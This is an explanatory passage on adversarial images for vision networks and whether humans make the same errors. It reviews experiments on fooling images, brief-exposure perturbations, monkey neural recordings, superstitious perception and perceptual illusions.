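The gap between how many people beat chance and how often they agreed with AlexNet was largest when there were 48 labels to choose from. In the "What is this?" version, the average person matched AlexNet on 4.78 of the 48 images (9.96%), while someone guessing would match on one image on average (2.08%). Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one match, the chance level. By that count, 156 of 174 people (90%) were above chance. A person could disagree with AlexNet on 46 images and still count as agreeing with it. Among the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels, nobody matched it on half of the images.

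Dujmović and colleagues worked out what this method would give for people wearing blindfolds, who would have a 1/48 chance of a match on each image. The probability of exactly k matches is

P(k) = C(48, k) × (1/48)^k × (47/48)^(48−k),

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 48. About 36.4% of the blindfolded people would have no matches, 37.2% would have one, and the remaining 26.4% would have two or more. Adding half of those with one match gives 26.4% + 18.6%, or 45%. So almost half of a group who could not see the pictures would count as agreeing with the network.

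The formula also shows why a weak tendency can look nearly universal. If everyone had a 10% chance of matching AlexNet on each image, about 98% of people would count as above chance, even though they would fail to match it on about nine images in ten.

Firestone was one of the journal's reviewers, and the journal published his signed comments with the replies of Dujmović and colleagues. He compared the two measures to two ways of testing the claim that a diet is totally ineffective. One can report the average weight loss or count how many people lost any weight. If 95% lost some, the diet is not *totally* ineffective, even if they lost very little. He and Zhou had wanted to refute the claim that the images were "totally unrecognizable", and counting people was enough. According to Firestone, Nguyen himself had written to say that the phrase "might have been an overstatement". Firestone also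 noted that blindfolded people score 45%, not 50%, which makes 90% slightly more impressive than it looks.

Dujmović and colleagues replied that Nguyen's paper had said only that it is *possible* to produce totally unrecognisable images, and had mentioned that some become recognisable once people know the label. They also thought Zhou and Firestone had claimed more than Firestone now remembered. Zhou and Firestone had written of "surprisingly universal agreement" and opened their paper by asking whether the human mind resembles these machines.

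Both measures are sound, and every experiment in the table shows some real agreement. But the comparison between human and machine vision depends on how much the two agree, which only the mean shows.

The blog reanalysis used a stricter count, including only people whose own scores were significantly better than guessing. This reduced the 98% in the first experiment to 81%, and the 81% for static to 8%. The drop for static is mostly because that experiment was short. Each person made only eight choices and needed about five matches to be counted. Three-quarters of the static images still passed the same kind of significance test, because each had answers from well over a hundred people.

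### What people were matching

Agreement with AlexNet varied widely around these averages. More than half of the people chose AlexNet's label for only one of the 48 patterned images, a picture of a chain-link fence labelled "chainlink fence". In the "What is this?" version, agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the images. AlexNet's label ranked about tenth in popularity on average, and people's most common choice was a different label for 79% of the images. Firestone objected that agreement was above chance on the other 27 images, which are a majority, and on far more images when people had only two labels to choose from. Both points are true, but guesses based on colour also work best in the two-label version.

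Dujmović and colleagues think that people mostly reached AlexNet's label by elimination. Someone looking at the image that AlexNet labelled "projector" can rule out "monarch butterfly" without any idea that the picture is supposed to be a projector. If so, people's agreement with AlexNet should fall when the other labels name objects that share the image's visible features.

To test this, the researchers showed people ten of the patterned images and asked them to choose from four labels for each. AlexNet's "volcano" has a bright orange curve in it, so the alternatives for that image were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have something of that shape and colour. A separate group saw the same images with random alternatives. People agreed with AlexNet 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when they were similar-looking objects, and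 guessing would give 25%. AlexNet had more than 99% confidence in its labels, although it could have chosen any of these alternatives.

Firestone called this "almost a form of 'double-dipping'", because the researchers, being human themselves, had picked labels that seemed to fit the pictures and then found that other people agreed. They acknowledged this danger and said they were not claiming that agreement would be close to chance if people could choose from all 1,000 labels. The objection is a good reason not to treat 28.5% as a general estimate. It is a weaker explanation for the 21-point fall, because a person who could see that a picture showed a volcano would not be drawn to "table lamp".

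The next experiment used different images from the same categories. Nguyen's program had produced five images for each category, and AlexNet classified all five with equal confidence. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the object, then tested new groups on the two sets with random alternatives. Agreement with AlexNet was far above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers reported that agreement for "tile roof" was 75% with one image and about 17% with another. If people and the network classified tile roofs in the same way, swapping one image for another should not have changed agreement so much.

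Agreement below chance is also informative. People who see nothing in a picture and choose among four labels should agree with the network about 25% of the time. If they agree less often, they must see something that leads them to a different label.

Firestone had an answer to this as well. He and Zhou had used the images that Nguyen's team chose to display. Their paper had also noted that people rejected the network's label for a few of these, and had left open whether any method could produce only images that people cannot decipher. A researcher who looks for indecipherable images will find some. This is a reasonable defence of the modest claim that people can often guess the label. It does not support the idea that people and networks share an understanding of the categories, since the network's confidence was the same for images people could decipher and images they could not.

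### New static

The same team looked for images on which people would do no better than guessing. They first tried Nguyen's fooling images for handwritten digits. People agreed with the network's label 13.5% of the time for the patterned images and 10.4% for static, while guessing among the ten digits would give 10%. Agreement on the patterned images was reliably above chance, but the researchers suspect that this came from a general tendency to answer "0" and "1".

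Then they made their own static images for networks trained on ImageNet. They started from random pixels and used gradients to change them until AlexNet or a later network called ResNet-18 gave the chosen label with more than 99% confidence. Two hundred people saw three of these images at a time, along with five photographs of the named object, and picked the image they thought contained it. They were right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing, and they did not identify any individual image significantly more often than chance. Firestone, who disliked most of the paper, called this experiment its most interesting contribution and agreed that people had performed at chance.

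This result differs from the 29% that Zhou and Firestone found with Nguyen's static, although the tasks were similar and the networks were just as confident. The most likely reason is that the two sets of images were made differently. Nguyen's program kept random changes over thousands of rounds, and visible clumps built up in the process. The gradient method can stop as soon as the confidence passes 99%, so it may have changed the original noise very little. In that case the new images resemble the altered panda, except that they started from static instead of a photograph. The robin static contains a weak clue, but a network can also be almost certain about a label for static in which people find no clue, so its confidence does not depend on there being one.

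### Images that fool ten networks

The journal's reviewers pointed out that a disagreement between people and AlexNet would mean little if other networks disagreed with AlexNet just as much, so Dujmović and colleagues ran a fifth experiment. They used ten networks, including AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. From 10,000 images produced by Nguyen's program, they chose 20 that at least nine of the networks labelled the same way, with a median confidence of 92.6%. One of the researchers had first removed any image that really did look like the object, so that only adversarial images were tested.

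This time the researchers asked 20 people to suggest three labels for each picture, and used the answers, rather than their own judgment, to choose the competing labels from the ImageNet list. A new group of 100 people then chose between these labels and the networks' label, while another 100 chose between the networks' label and random alternatives. Agreement with the networks was well above the 25% expected from guessing when the alternatives were random, and slightly but reliably below 25% when the alternatives were based on people's suggestions.

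Pairs of networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time. People agreed with each other more than they agreed with the networks, so they did see something in the pictures, but usually something other than the networks' label. Goodfellow had argued that if brains made the same kind of mistake as networks, images that fool many networks would also work as illusions on people. At least for these 20 images, brains do not make the same kind of mistake.

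Zhou and Firestone had predicted that people will tend to judge that such images resemble the object in the networks' label. Their "knowable noise" conjecture applies to images with visible noise that fool several networks, and still fool them after changes such as rotation, provided that the networks are about as accurate as people on ordinary pictures. The result with random alternatives fits the conjecture, since people saw more resemblance to the networks' label than to a randomly chosen one. The result with the competing labels does not fit if "resemble" means that the picture looks more like that object than like other things. The new static is not a fair test, because the researchers made each image against a single network and did not require it to fool any others.

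All ten networks were of the same general kind as AlexNet and had been trained on ImageNet. Dujmović and colleagues allow that a different design, or training on pictures closer to what people see, might bring networks nearer to human answers. Other research has moved from constructed images to natural ones. *When will AI misclassify?* (2023) reports five experiments on whether untrained people can predict when and how machines will misclassify natural images. Unlike static, photographs have a correct label that people can compare with the machine's answer.

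### Whether eyesight explains the difference

Zhou and Firestone suggest that people cannot see the object a network identifies in some images because eyes and monitors lose fine detail that the network receives. Nobody could see a gibbon in the altered panda image, however well they know what a gibbon looks like, because such changes are often too small to show on a screen. People may therefore fail at these images before they can use their knowledge of objects, in which case the failure would not show that they sort objects differently from networks.

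This explanation is convincing for the panda, but Dujmović and colleagues give two reasons why it cannot be the main one for adversarial images in general. First, the same program produced some patterned images on which people agreed with the network and others on which they did not, and it would be odd if the network relied on invisible detail only in the second group. Second, some methods fool networks with changes that anyone can see, such as different colours or an unusual pose. People notice these changes and still name the object correctly, so here the network is relying on features that people can see but ignore.

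In his review, Firestone accepted this for patterned images but still applied the explanation to static. He cited Elsayed and colleagues, who included a model of the eye in their method and produced images that do influence people.

A single pixel on an ordinary monitor is close to the limit of what the eye can resolve, so his explanation is plausible. But people might also fail because they cannot add up thousands of faint cues scattered across a picture, even if they can see each speck. Better eyesight would not remove that difference in how people and networks process images. Enlarging the static until every speck is easy to see would help separate the two explanations, but neither team reports such a test.

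### What a forced choice can show

When people pick the network's label more often than they would by guessing, the picture and the label must share some visible feature, so some of the network's stranger answers are not arbitrary. This does not prove that the network used the same feature. People can see red stitching in the "baseball" image, but AlexNet's score could also depend on details that nobody notices.

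The experiments also cannot show that people recognised anything. In a forced choice, a person must pick the best option available, and can choose correctly by eliminating the others or following a hint of colour. Even the people who answered "What is this?" were given a list of 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone say that their participants probably did not recognise most of the images, and would have struggled to name the objects without some idea of the options. The parity reply needs cases where people make the network's mistake, but someone who picks the most robin-like of eight squares of static because a researcher asked them to has not mistaken it for a robin.

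Zhou and Firestone answer that the network also has to pick a label from a list, and that nothing in its design separates quick recognition from slower guesswork, so it may not be recognising anything either. This weakens the charge that the network made an absurd mistake, but it also makes it harder to credit the network with recognising robins in photographs, where it picks from the same list in the same way.

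In *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, an earlier version of their work, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100% after each choice. The ratings were far below the network's average of 99.6%, for patterned images as well as static. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because people reported how sure they felt, while the network's figure comes from softmax.

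Zhou and Firestone suggest treating the participants as a crowd of voters and putting their votes through softmax too. Suppose 200 people choose among eight static images, and 60 pick one image while 20 pick each of the others. If the scores are vote counts, softmax gives the leading image almost exactly 100%. If the scores are vote shares, 0.3 and 0.1, it gives the same image about 15%.

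## Whether images can be built to fool people

Researchers who attack a network can usually read all its parameters and use them to design the attack, but nobody can do this with a brain. When a picture designed to fool AlexNet has no effect on people, that may be because people see better, or only because nobody designed the picture to fool people. The comparison may therefore be unfair, which matters to the argument from error because that argument assumes that people do not make the network's mistakes.

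Transfer partly gets around the problem, because an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one that the attacker has never examined. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) treated the brain as another such network. Goodfellow, who had argued that such images do not fool people, worked on the paper.

### Brief exposures

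The team altered photographs from three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each alteration pushed ten ImageNet networks towards the other label in the pair. Some of the networks first blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. The team kept only the images that fooled all ten. Colour values, which run from 0 to 255, changed by up to 32. People could see the change on a screen, but with enough time they generally still named the original object.

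Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random black-and-white patterns that interrupted visual processing. They then pressed one of two buttons. For comparison, they also saw photographs with the same alteration added upside down. This adds as much noise, but it no longer lines up with the object.

People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up than when it was upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which includes this experiment, puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval). Only 22 of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs did worse with the upright version. By contrast, the attack succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that the team had not used to make the alterations, while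 the upside-down version almost never changed those networks' labels.

In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "dog" and "cat" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They tended to choose the label that the alteration favoured, so the alteration did more than degrade the picture. This tendency was reliable only when people answered quickly.

People who pressed the wrong button when the right answer was available came fairly close to making the network's error. But at these speeds they also got some unaltered photographs wrong. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit on 50 people, who made errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the upside-down controls. The 4.6-point gap is within the range for brief exposures, but the researchers accept that part of the effect may arise because the alteration covers details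 that distinguish cats from dogs.

Elsayed and colleagues judged that their images generally do not fool people who have no time limit, and they give two possible reasons. The visual cortex has many feedback connections, which the networks lacked, and given enough time these may make people more robust. Or people may be vulnerable however long they look, but to images that an attack on networks without feedback would not find. We cannot tell from the experiment which explanation is right, but if it is the second, the fairness objection is also right.

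### Choosing between two altered pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether much smaller changes affect people who can look for as long as they like. They showed participants two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The changes were at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels out of 255. Three experiments of this kind had just under 400 people each.

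In one experiment, people saw two versions of a picture, one altered by a program towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they had to say which looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. In simpler versions of the experiment, people might just have preferred the sharper or less distorted picture. Asking both questions rules this out, because such a preference would not change with the question. Across all sizes of change, people chose the picture altered towards the category they were asked about 55% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

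With the smallest change to the images, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a network that had played no part in making the images chose it 85.3% of the time. The human effect is statistically reliable because many people made many choices, but one person's answers alone would be hard to distinguish from guesses.

When people saw a single altered picture and had to say what it showed, they made relatively few errors, even at 16 levels. An alteration could make one picture of an omelette seem slightly more cat-like than another without making anyone think it showed a cat. Also, when people were asked which of two pictures looked more like a cat, they could reasonably pick one even if neither looked much like a cat.

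The experiments show that people and networks share some sensitivity. Images that biased a separate network more also tended to bias people more, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.29). People were affected by images made with convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbourhoods, and by images made with self-attention networks, which can compare distant parts directly. When the two kinds were compared directly, people found the self-attention images more like the target, and the alterations in those images followed the edges of objects more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural pictures, and that this does not depend on the networks being built like the brain.

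### Changing what people report

The largest effects on people come from images made with networks that are harder to fool. These networks are trained on perturbed images with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training, which tends to make them rely on patterns that people can also see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter photographs and asked people what the altered photographs showed.

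They limited the total change to the picture, where the earlier experiments had limited the change to each pixel. If δ₁ to δ_n are the changes to the n colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the size of the whole change is

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_n²).

Each picture had 150,528 colour values. On this scale, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the greatest possible distance is 388. The main limit on how far a picture could be changed was 30, because random noise of that size does not stop people recognising objects.

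The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine animal labels. Changes made with an ordinary network had almost no effect on their answers. When the changes were made with an adversarially trained network and had a size of 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, participants chose it 60% of the time, while guessing would have produced it 11% of the time. The disruption was about the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

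These people changed their answer even though the original label was still on the list. But the altered pictures often visibly contain parts of the new animal. When the researchers aimed for two animals at once, they describe the program as combining recognisable features of both in creative ways. If a program has drawn parts of a bird into a photograph of a dog, someone who answers "bird" has seen something that is there. The altered panda has no visible gibbon parts, so a person who called it a gibbon would be mistaken.

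A limit of 30 also allows large changes to a picture. The scale adds up squared differences, so replacing part of one photograph with part of another uses up the squared limit roughly in proportion to the area replaced. Since (30/130)² is about 0.05, someone can replace about a twentieth of the picture, or a square about 50 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, note that above a distance of about 20, someone can change people's answers just by pasting in an object, without using a model of vision.

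Gaziv and colleagues compared their method with simply blending the photograph with one of the target animal, up to the same limit. Blending had no effect, so the network's changes used the allowed distance much more efficiently. But blending is a weak comparison, and pasting would have been a harder test. Blending spreads the change thinly over the whole picture, and at a distance of 30 the target photograph typically makes up less than a quarter of the result.

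They also started from random coloured noise, and people then chose the intended animal 70% of the time. People had to pick the best of nine labels, none of which was right for noise, so the result is not a clear human equivalent of the robin static. The pictures of some animals were often unconvincing.

Networks with adversarial training can also make the opposite mistake, because training a network to ignore small changes can make it ignore some that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes that altered what people said a picture showed, but these networks kept the old label. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that a network can resist attacks and still not sort pictures as people do.

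### Faces and noise

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, altered human faces to look more like monkey faces, and monkey faces and noise to look more like human faces. One method blended in the closest face of the other kind. Another used a network fitted to recordings from 22 neurons in a monkey's face-selective areas. Four or five online participants judged each picture, viewing it for at least a second and choosing between two labels.

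When the images were changed the most, the best method made people answer "monkey" for 64% of the human faces, "human" for 77% of the monkey faces, and "face" for 94% of the noise pictures. Images made to fool 14 ordinary networks generally did not fool people, and they did not affect the activity of face-selective neurons in two monkeys.

Yuan and colleagues estimated how much an image had to change, measured as the average squared change per pixel, to get the new label half the time. Getting a human face labeled as a monkey face took a change of 750 for people and 2.1 for networks. The reverse took 550 and 4.3. The statement that networks are over 100 times easier to fool is based on these squared values. Measured as distances, the ratios are about 19 and 11. The team thinks even its own ratio is probably too high, because it could search for the best attack on a network far more easily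 than for the best attack on a person.

With noise, the result was reversed. Half of the people reported a face after a change of only about 70, while the networks needed a change of 5,310. Replacing the noise with the closest real face would have worked every time and needed a change of only about 1,880, but the search failed to find that solution. The networks also had to score "human face" above 1,000 other labels, while people only had to choose between "face" and "non-face". The result therefore does not show that networks are better than people at recognising noise. The fairness objection is that a weak attack can make people look robust, and the same is true of networks.

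These people also may not have made an error. The most successful method for noise mixed a real face into it, so anyone who reported a face in that picture had detected one, even if it was faint. They also knew from the question to look for faces.

### Recordings from a monkey's brain

Guo and colleagues came closer to attacking a brain directly. They recorded from 21 sites in one monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing important for recognising objects. They fitted an adversarially trained network to predict how each site would respond, used it to design small changes to photographs, and showed the monkey each altered photograph for 100 milliseconds. They then refitted the network to the new recordings and repeated the process over six days.

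For the smallest changes, the effect on the sites grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days. The measured robustness of the monkey's brain fell because the researchers had learned more about it, and presumably not because it had become more fragile.

The team compared sites in the monkey's brain with units inside a network by taking the largest shift in response they could produce with an image change of a given size and dividing it by the response's normal variation between photographs. Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, while units in adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The researchers had full access to the networks but only an approximate model of the brain, so the sites could be more sensitive than measured, but not less.

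Some of the effects look surprisingly like a network's errors. Each site responds strongly to some categories and weakly to others. On the scale used to measure changes to a picture, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73. A change of about 2.5 was enough, on average, to make a picture from a weak-response category produce as strong a response as one from a strong-response category. A change of 10 produced 310 nerve impulses a second, compared with 216 for the strong-response categories, and the altered picture usually did not look like anything from those categories.

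But the responses of a few neurons don't show whether the monkey mistook one object for another. The monkey only had to keep its eyes still, and nobody tested what it recognised. Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition may be less robust than commonly assumed, or that the brain may correct the errors by combining many neurons or at a later stage. The experiments with people do not settle this, because the change that disrupted about 90% of their answers had a size of 30, far larger than the change that altered a neural site's preferences.

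*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) uses a model to design image changes that shift the activity of whole groups of neurons in the same part of the macaque brain. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) tests models fitted to human brain scans, mostly with image changes too small for people to notice. It finds brain-like behaviour in the models built on adversarially trained networks but not in those built on ordinary ones.

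### How far the results support parity

The table shows the studies on the distance scale from 0 to 388, with the other measures converted to that scale and an adjustment for picture size. The figure for Veerabadran and colleagues is an upper limit.

| Study | Viewing time | Size of change | Effect on people or monkeys | Effect on networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63–71 ms, then masks | 49 | Errors rose by 4–9 points | Attack succeeded 57–89% of the time |
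| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest change | Unlimited | 3 | Predicted picture chosen 52% of the time | Predicted picture chosen 85.3% of the time |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 ms | 30 | About 90% of answers left the original label | Similar disruption at about half the change |
| Yuan and colleagues, human face to monkey face | At least 1 s | 42 for people, 2 for networks | New label half the time | New label half the time |
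| Guo and colleagues | 100 ms | Up to 10 | Sites about a tenth as sensitive as ordinary network units | Adversarially trained units slightly less sensitive than sites |

Among the experiments on people, the one by Gaziv and colleagues found the smallest gap between people and networks, but it used networks trained to resist attack. The parity reply was meant to defend ordinary networks like AlexNet, and people barely respond to the changes that fool those networks. The similarity between people and adversarially trained networks therefore does not help defend ordinary ones. It is still evidence against the broader claim that all artificial networks, and no people, make confident mistakes after small changes.

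The results also show that images which fool many networks have some effect on people, contrary to Goodfellow's premise. But none of these experiments clearly produced the most useful case for parity, in which a person with plenty of time changes their mind about what a picture shows even though nothing in it looks like the new object. The subtle changes shifted people's choices slightly and left their descriptions mostly intact, while the changes that altered their descriptions added visible parts of the new object to the picture.

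An image that fools people who have no time limit would also be hard to recognise. Researchers usually decide what an altered photograph really shows by asking people who have time to look. If those people are fooled as well, then by the usual test the picture has changed category and nobody has made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues accept that showing people had been fooled without a time limit would require a better standard than human labels. The original photograph could supply one, since the camera recorded a dog, but once a program has redrawn enough of the picture, it is no longer a record of that dog.

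The attacks may also have been too weak to produce the missing case. Even the closest comparison, by Gaziv and colleagues, was uneven. They made the images with one network and tested them on people and on a second network of the same design, trained on the same photographs from a different random start. The second network was much more like the first than a brain is, so the finding that people withstand about twice as much change as the second network may exaggerate how robust people are.

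An equally strong attack on a person would require knowing how that person's answers depend on every colour value in a picture. With 150,528 values and 130 trials in a session, as in that experiment, testing each value once would take more than 1,150 sessions, and one answer per value would be far too noisy to use. Nguyen's program needed only a network's outputs, so in principle it could run on people, but it took thousands of rounds to make the static that the network classified as a robin. Using a better model of the brain is more practical. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating their day-by-day procedure with people's answers in place of a monkey's neurons.

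## Human illusions, and whether networks have them too

People also see things that are not there in pictures that nobody designed to fool them. *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2003) describes the closest human counterpart to the robin static. A few observers looked at frame after frame of white noise, in which each pixel's brightness is random and unrelated to that of its neighbours. In one experiment they had to detect the letter S, and in another a smile inside the outline of a face. No frame contained either, but the observers firmly believed they had seen them.

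### Recovering the letter from the answers

Gosselin and Schyns could also work out roughly what the observers had been looking for. They used a method that, according to *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*, began in research on hearing. The researcher averages all the noise frames to which an observer answered "yes", pixel by pixel, then averages all the "no" frames, and subtracts one from the other:

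c = (average of "yes" frames) − (average of "no" frames).

Psychologists call the result, c, a classification image. If the observer pressed the keys at random, both averages would be the same flat grey, and the subtraction would leave nothing. But if the observer says "yes" slightly more often when the noise happens to be darker along an S-shaped curve, the pixels on that curve will be darker in the "yes" average than in the "no" average. Pixels elsewhere don't affect the answer, so they cancel out, and an S appears.

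The effect on each pixel is small. Suppose brightness varies with a standard deviation of 1, and an observer weighs 400 pixels along the S equally and says "yes" whenever they are darker than usual overall. Each of those pixels will differ by about 0.08 between the average "yes" frame and the average "no" frame. After 10,000 frames, chance alone produces differences of about 0.02, so the S stands out. After 500 frames, chance differences are about 0.09 and hide the S. Real observers are less consistent than this, which weakens the signal further. Experiments with noise alone have typically required thousands of trials from each person, according to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*.

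The classification image is an estimate of the observer's template, the pattern they compare with each frame. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) describes the aim as finding a decision rule that makes the same mistakes as the observer. In a later experiment by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns, described on the blog cogsci.nl, people looked for faces in noise, and individual participants' answers produced rough outlines of faces. These pictures show that the answers were not random, but not that anyone saw a face or a letter. Somebody who answered "yes" to every frame with a dark curve in the right place, without seeing a letter, would produce the same S, so we have to rely on what the observers said they saw.

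The same calculation works on a classifier, and a computer can run far more trials than a person. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, a network that classified 99.2% of its test digits correctly sorted a million noise images. For each digit from 0 to 7, the average of the images it assigned to that digit clearly looked like the digit. A much simpler classifier produced averages that people could not read, but they classified 47.6% of real digits correctly when used as templates, compared with 25.8% for the readable averages. So the noise a classifier assigns to a label can carry information about the category even if people see no likeness. With the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the averages did not look like the objects at all.

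Laflamme and Enns, in *Superstitious Perception* (2019), had people and a network, AlexNet, look for a target in white noise. They asked people to use either an active or a passive strategy, and set the network's threshold so that it reported the target as often as people did. In the passive condition, people's false reports tended to come on frames that happened to contain some trace of the target. In the active condition they did not, and Laflamme and Enns suggest that people were responding to something from memory and ignoring the noise. The network's answers were closer to those in the passive condition. Laflamme also reports, in *Superstitious perception in humans and convolutional neural networks* (2017), that AlexNet's classification images resembled people's but its answers were more consistent.

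This is fairly good evidence for the parity reply, because people and AlexNet had similar false positives on noise that nobody had constructed to fool either of them. But the similarity covers only faint resemblances, at a threshold the researchers chose, and does not extend to errors made with 99% confidence.

### Faces in noise

Everyday pareidolia is a milder error than this. Rieth, Lee and colleagues point out in *Faces in the mist* (2011) that people do not mistake objects that look like faces for actual faces, however compelling the likeness. Their experiments came closer to producing a real mistake.

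The researchers told students to press one key if a picture could contain a face and another if not, and to expect a face about half the time. Each picture appeared for at most 600 milliseconds. The backgrounds were random arrangements of dark blobs in three sizes. In the first 80 trials, half of the pictures also contained a real face. The researchers then showed only noise, without telling the students, for 40 more practice trials and 480 main trials. In total, 699 students took part in three versions of the experiment, one of which used letters.

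In the first version, students reported a face in 5% of the noise pictures while real faces were still mixed in, and in 39% during the main trials. These figures leave out about a quarter of the students, some because they almost never reported a face in pure noise. With everyone included, the main-trial figure was 32%. Afterwards, the vast majority of students in the study were convinced that some of the main trials had contained real faces or letters.

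The students kept expecting faces, and when no clear ones came they accepted weaker evidence, although the noise had not become more face-like. AlexNet has no equivalent of this, because it gives a picture the same scores whatever it processed before.

However, the students were not just guessing. When the researchers put a face-sized oval in every picture, the group's classification image had dark patches where the eyes, nose and mouth would be. Without the oval, the image had no obvious structure, which Rieth and colleagues attribute to people finding faces in different parts of the picture. In earlier brain scans with the same kind of noise, an area that responds more to faces than to most other objects was selectively active when people reported a face. A false report therefore seems to involve some of the same processing as a correct one.

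It is less clear how much people agree on the faces they see in noise. *A machine learning approach to predict perceptual decisions* tested seven adults on 402 white-noise images and shows one that six of them called a face. But if each person had called a random third of the images faces, about three images would have got six or more votes by chance. People also differ in how readily they see things in noise. *You Don't See What I See* links certain personality traits to a greater likelihood of seeing something that isn't there.

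### Illusions as best guesses

The standard explanation for many illusions is that an image could come from many different scenes, and the visual system picks the most likely one based on what scenes are usually like. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson made this argument about motion in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (2002). In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026), Ranka and Chopra credit them with showing that illusions arise naturally in a system that makes the best possible guess under expectations suited to natural scenes.

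Adelson's checker shadow illusion shows a checkerboard with a cylinder casting a shadow across it. Square A is a dark square in full light, and square B is a light square in the shadow. The two are the same grey on the page, but B looks much lighter. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how people interpret the shadow and the solid shapes in the scene.

The light L that reaches the eye from a surface depends on the light I falling on it and the share R that it reflects:

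L = R × I.

Suppose 30 units of light reach the eye from each square. If 100 units fall on A, it reflects 0.3 of the light, so its paint is dark. If the shadow cuts the light on B to 50 units, B reflects 0.6 of it, so its paint is light. The squares can send the same amount of light to the eye only because B's paint is lighter.

A different scene would produce the same image. There might be no shadow at all, just a board on which somebody has painted one region darker in imitation of a shadow. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two scenes are

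P(shadow | image) / P(painted | image) = [P(image | shadow) / P(image | painted)] × [P(shadow) / P(painted)].

Both scenes are equally likely to produce the image, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds equal the second. If real shadows are a thousand times as common as painted imitations, the odds are a thousand to one that B has lighter paint. That answer would be correct for a real board, and it is wrong only about the grey on the page, which people rarely need to know.

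Expectations matter more when the evidence is weak. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) showed 74 people moving dots that either formed a walking person or were scrambled, under four levels of visual noise. They told one group that 75% of the displays would contain a walker and the other group 25%, although the true figure was 50%. The first group should therefore have started with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a walker, and the second with odds of 1 to 3. To take invented numbers, if a clear display favours a walker by 100 to 1, the odds become 300 to 1 and about 33 to 1, and both groups should say "yes". If a noisy display favours a walker by only 2 to 1, the odds become 6 to 1 and 2 to 3, and the groups should disagree. In the experiment, the group that expected more walkers did say "yes" more often, and the groups differed most under the heaviest noise. The experiment does not show whether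 the expectation changed what people saw or only which answer they gave.

This kind of explanation is risky because a researcher who chooses the expectation after seeing the error can make almost any error look sensible. It is convincing for the checker shadow because shadows are common and painted imitations of them are rare, which anyone can check without reference to the illusion. Explanations of network errors should also rest on expectations that can be checked independently of the error.

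### Tests on classifiers and image generators

If illusions come from expectations about natural scenes, a network trained on photographs might acquire them too. Several teams tested this before today's image generators appeared. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Benjamin and others, in which classifiers trained only to recognise objects in photographs gave illusion-like responses to contrasts of brightness or size. Ranka and Chopra describe two more studies from that year. In one, by Ward, illusions biased the decisions of two families of classifier in the same direction as human perception. In the other, Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained networks to remove noise and blur from photographs, then fed them illusions and measured the shifts in brightness and colour in the restored images.

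In 2021, Kubota and colleagues trained networks on people's judgments of brightness illusions. The networks came to match those judgments closely, and sometimes produced a stronger illusion than people report. This shows that a network can give illusory answers, which is not surprising when it has been trained on them. It provides very little evidence about whether the network reaches those answers as people do, since a printed list of illusions and typical responses would also give the right output.

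An illusion would be stronger evidence of a similar process if nobody had trained the network to have it and it grew or disappeared under the same conditions as in people. Even then, the network could produce the illusion in a different way. The best-guess account describes what a visual system should conclude from an image, but not how it calculates this. Two quite different systems could both learn that shadows darken surfaces and so make the same mistake about the checkerboard.

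Ranka and Chopra recently studied denoising image generators, which have learned to recover a clean picture from one with added noise. They used 35 colour illusions, each containing two patches of identical colour that look different to people because of their surroundings. They compared the activity at the two patches at every layer of a network.

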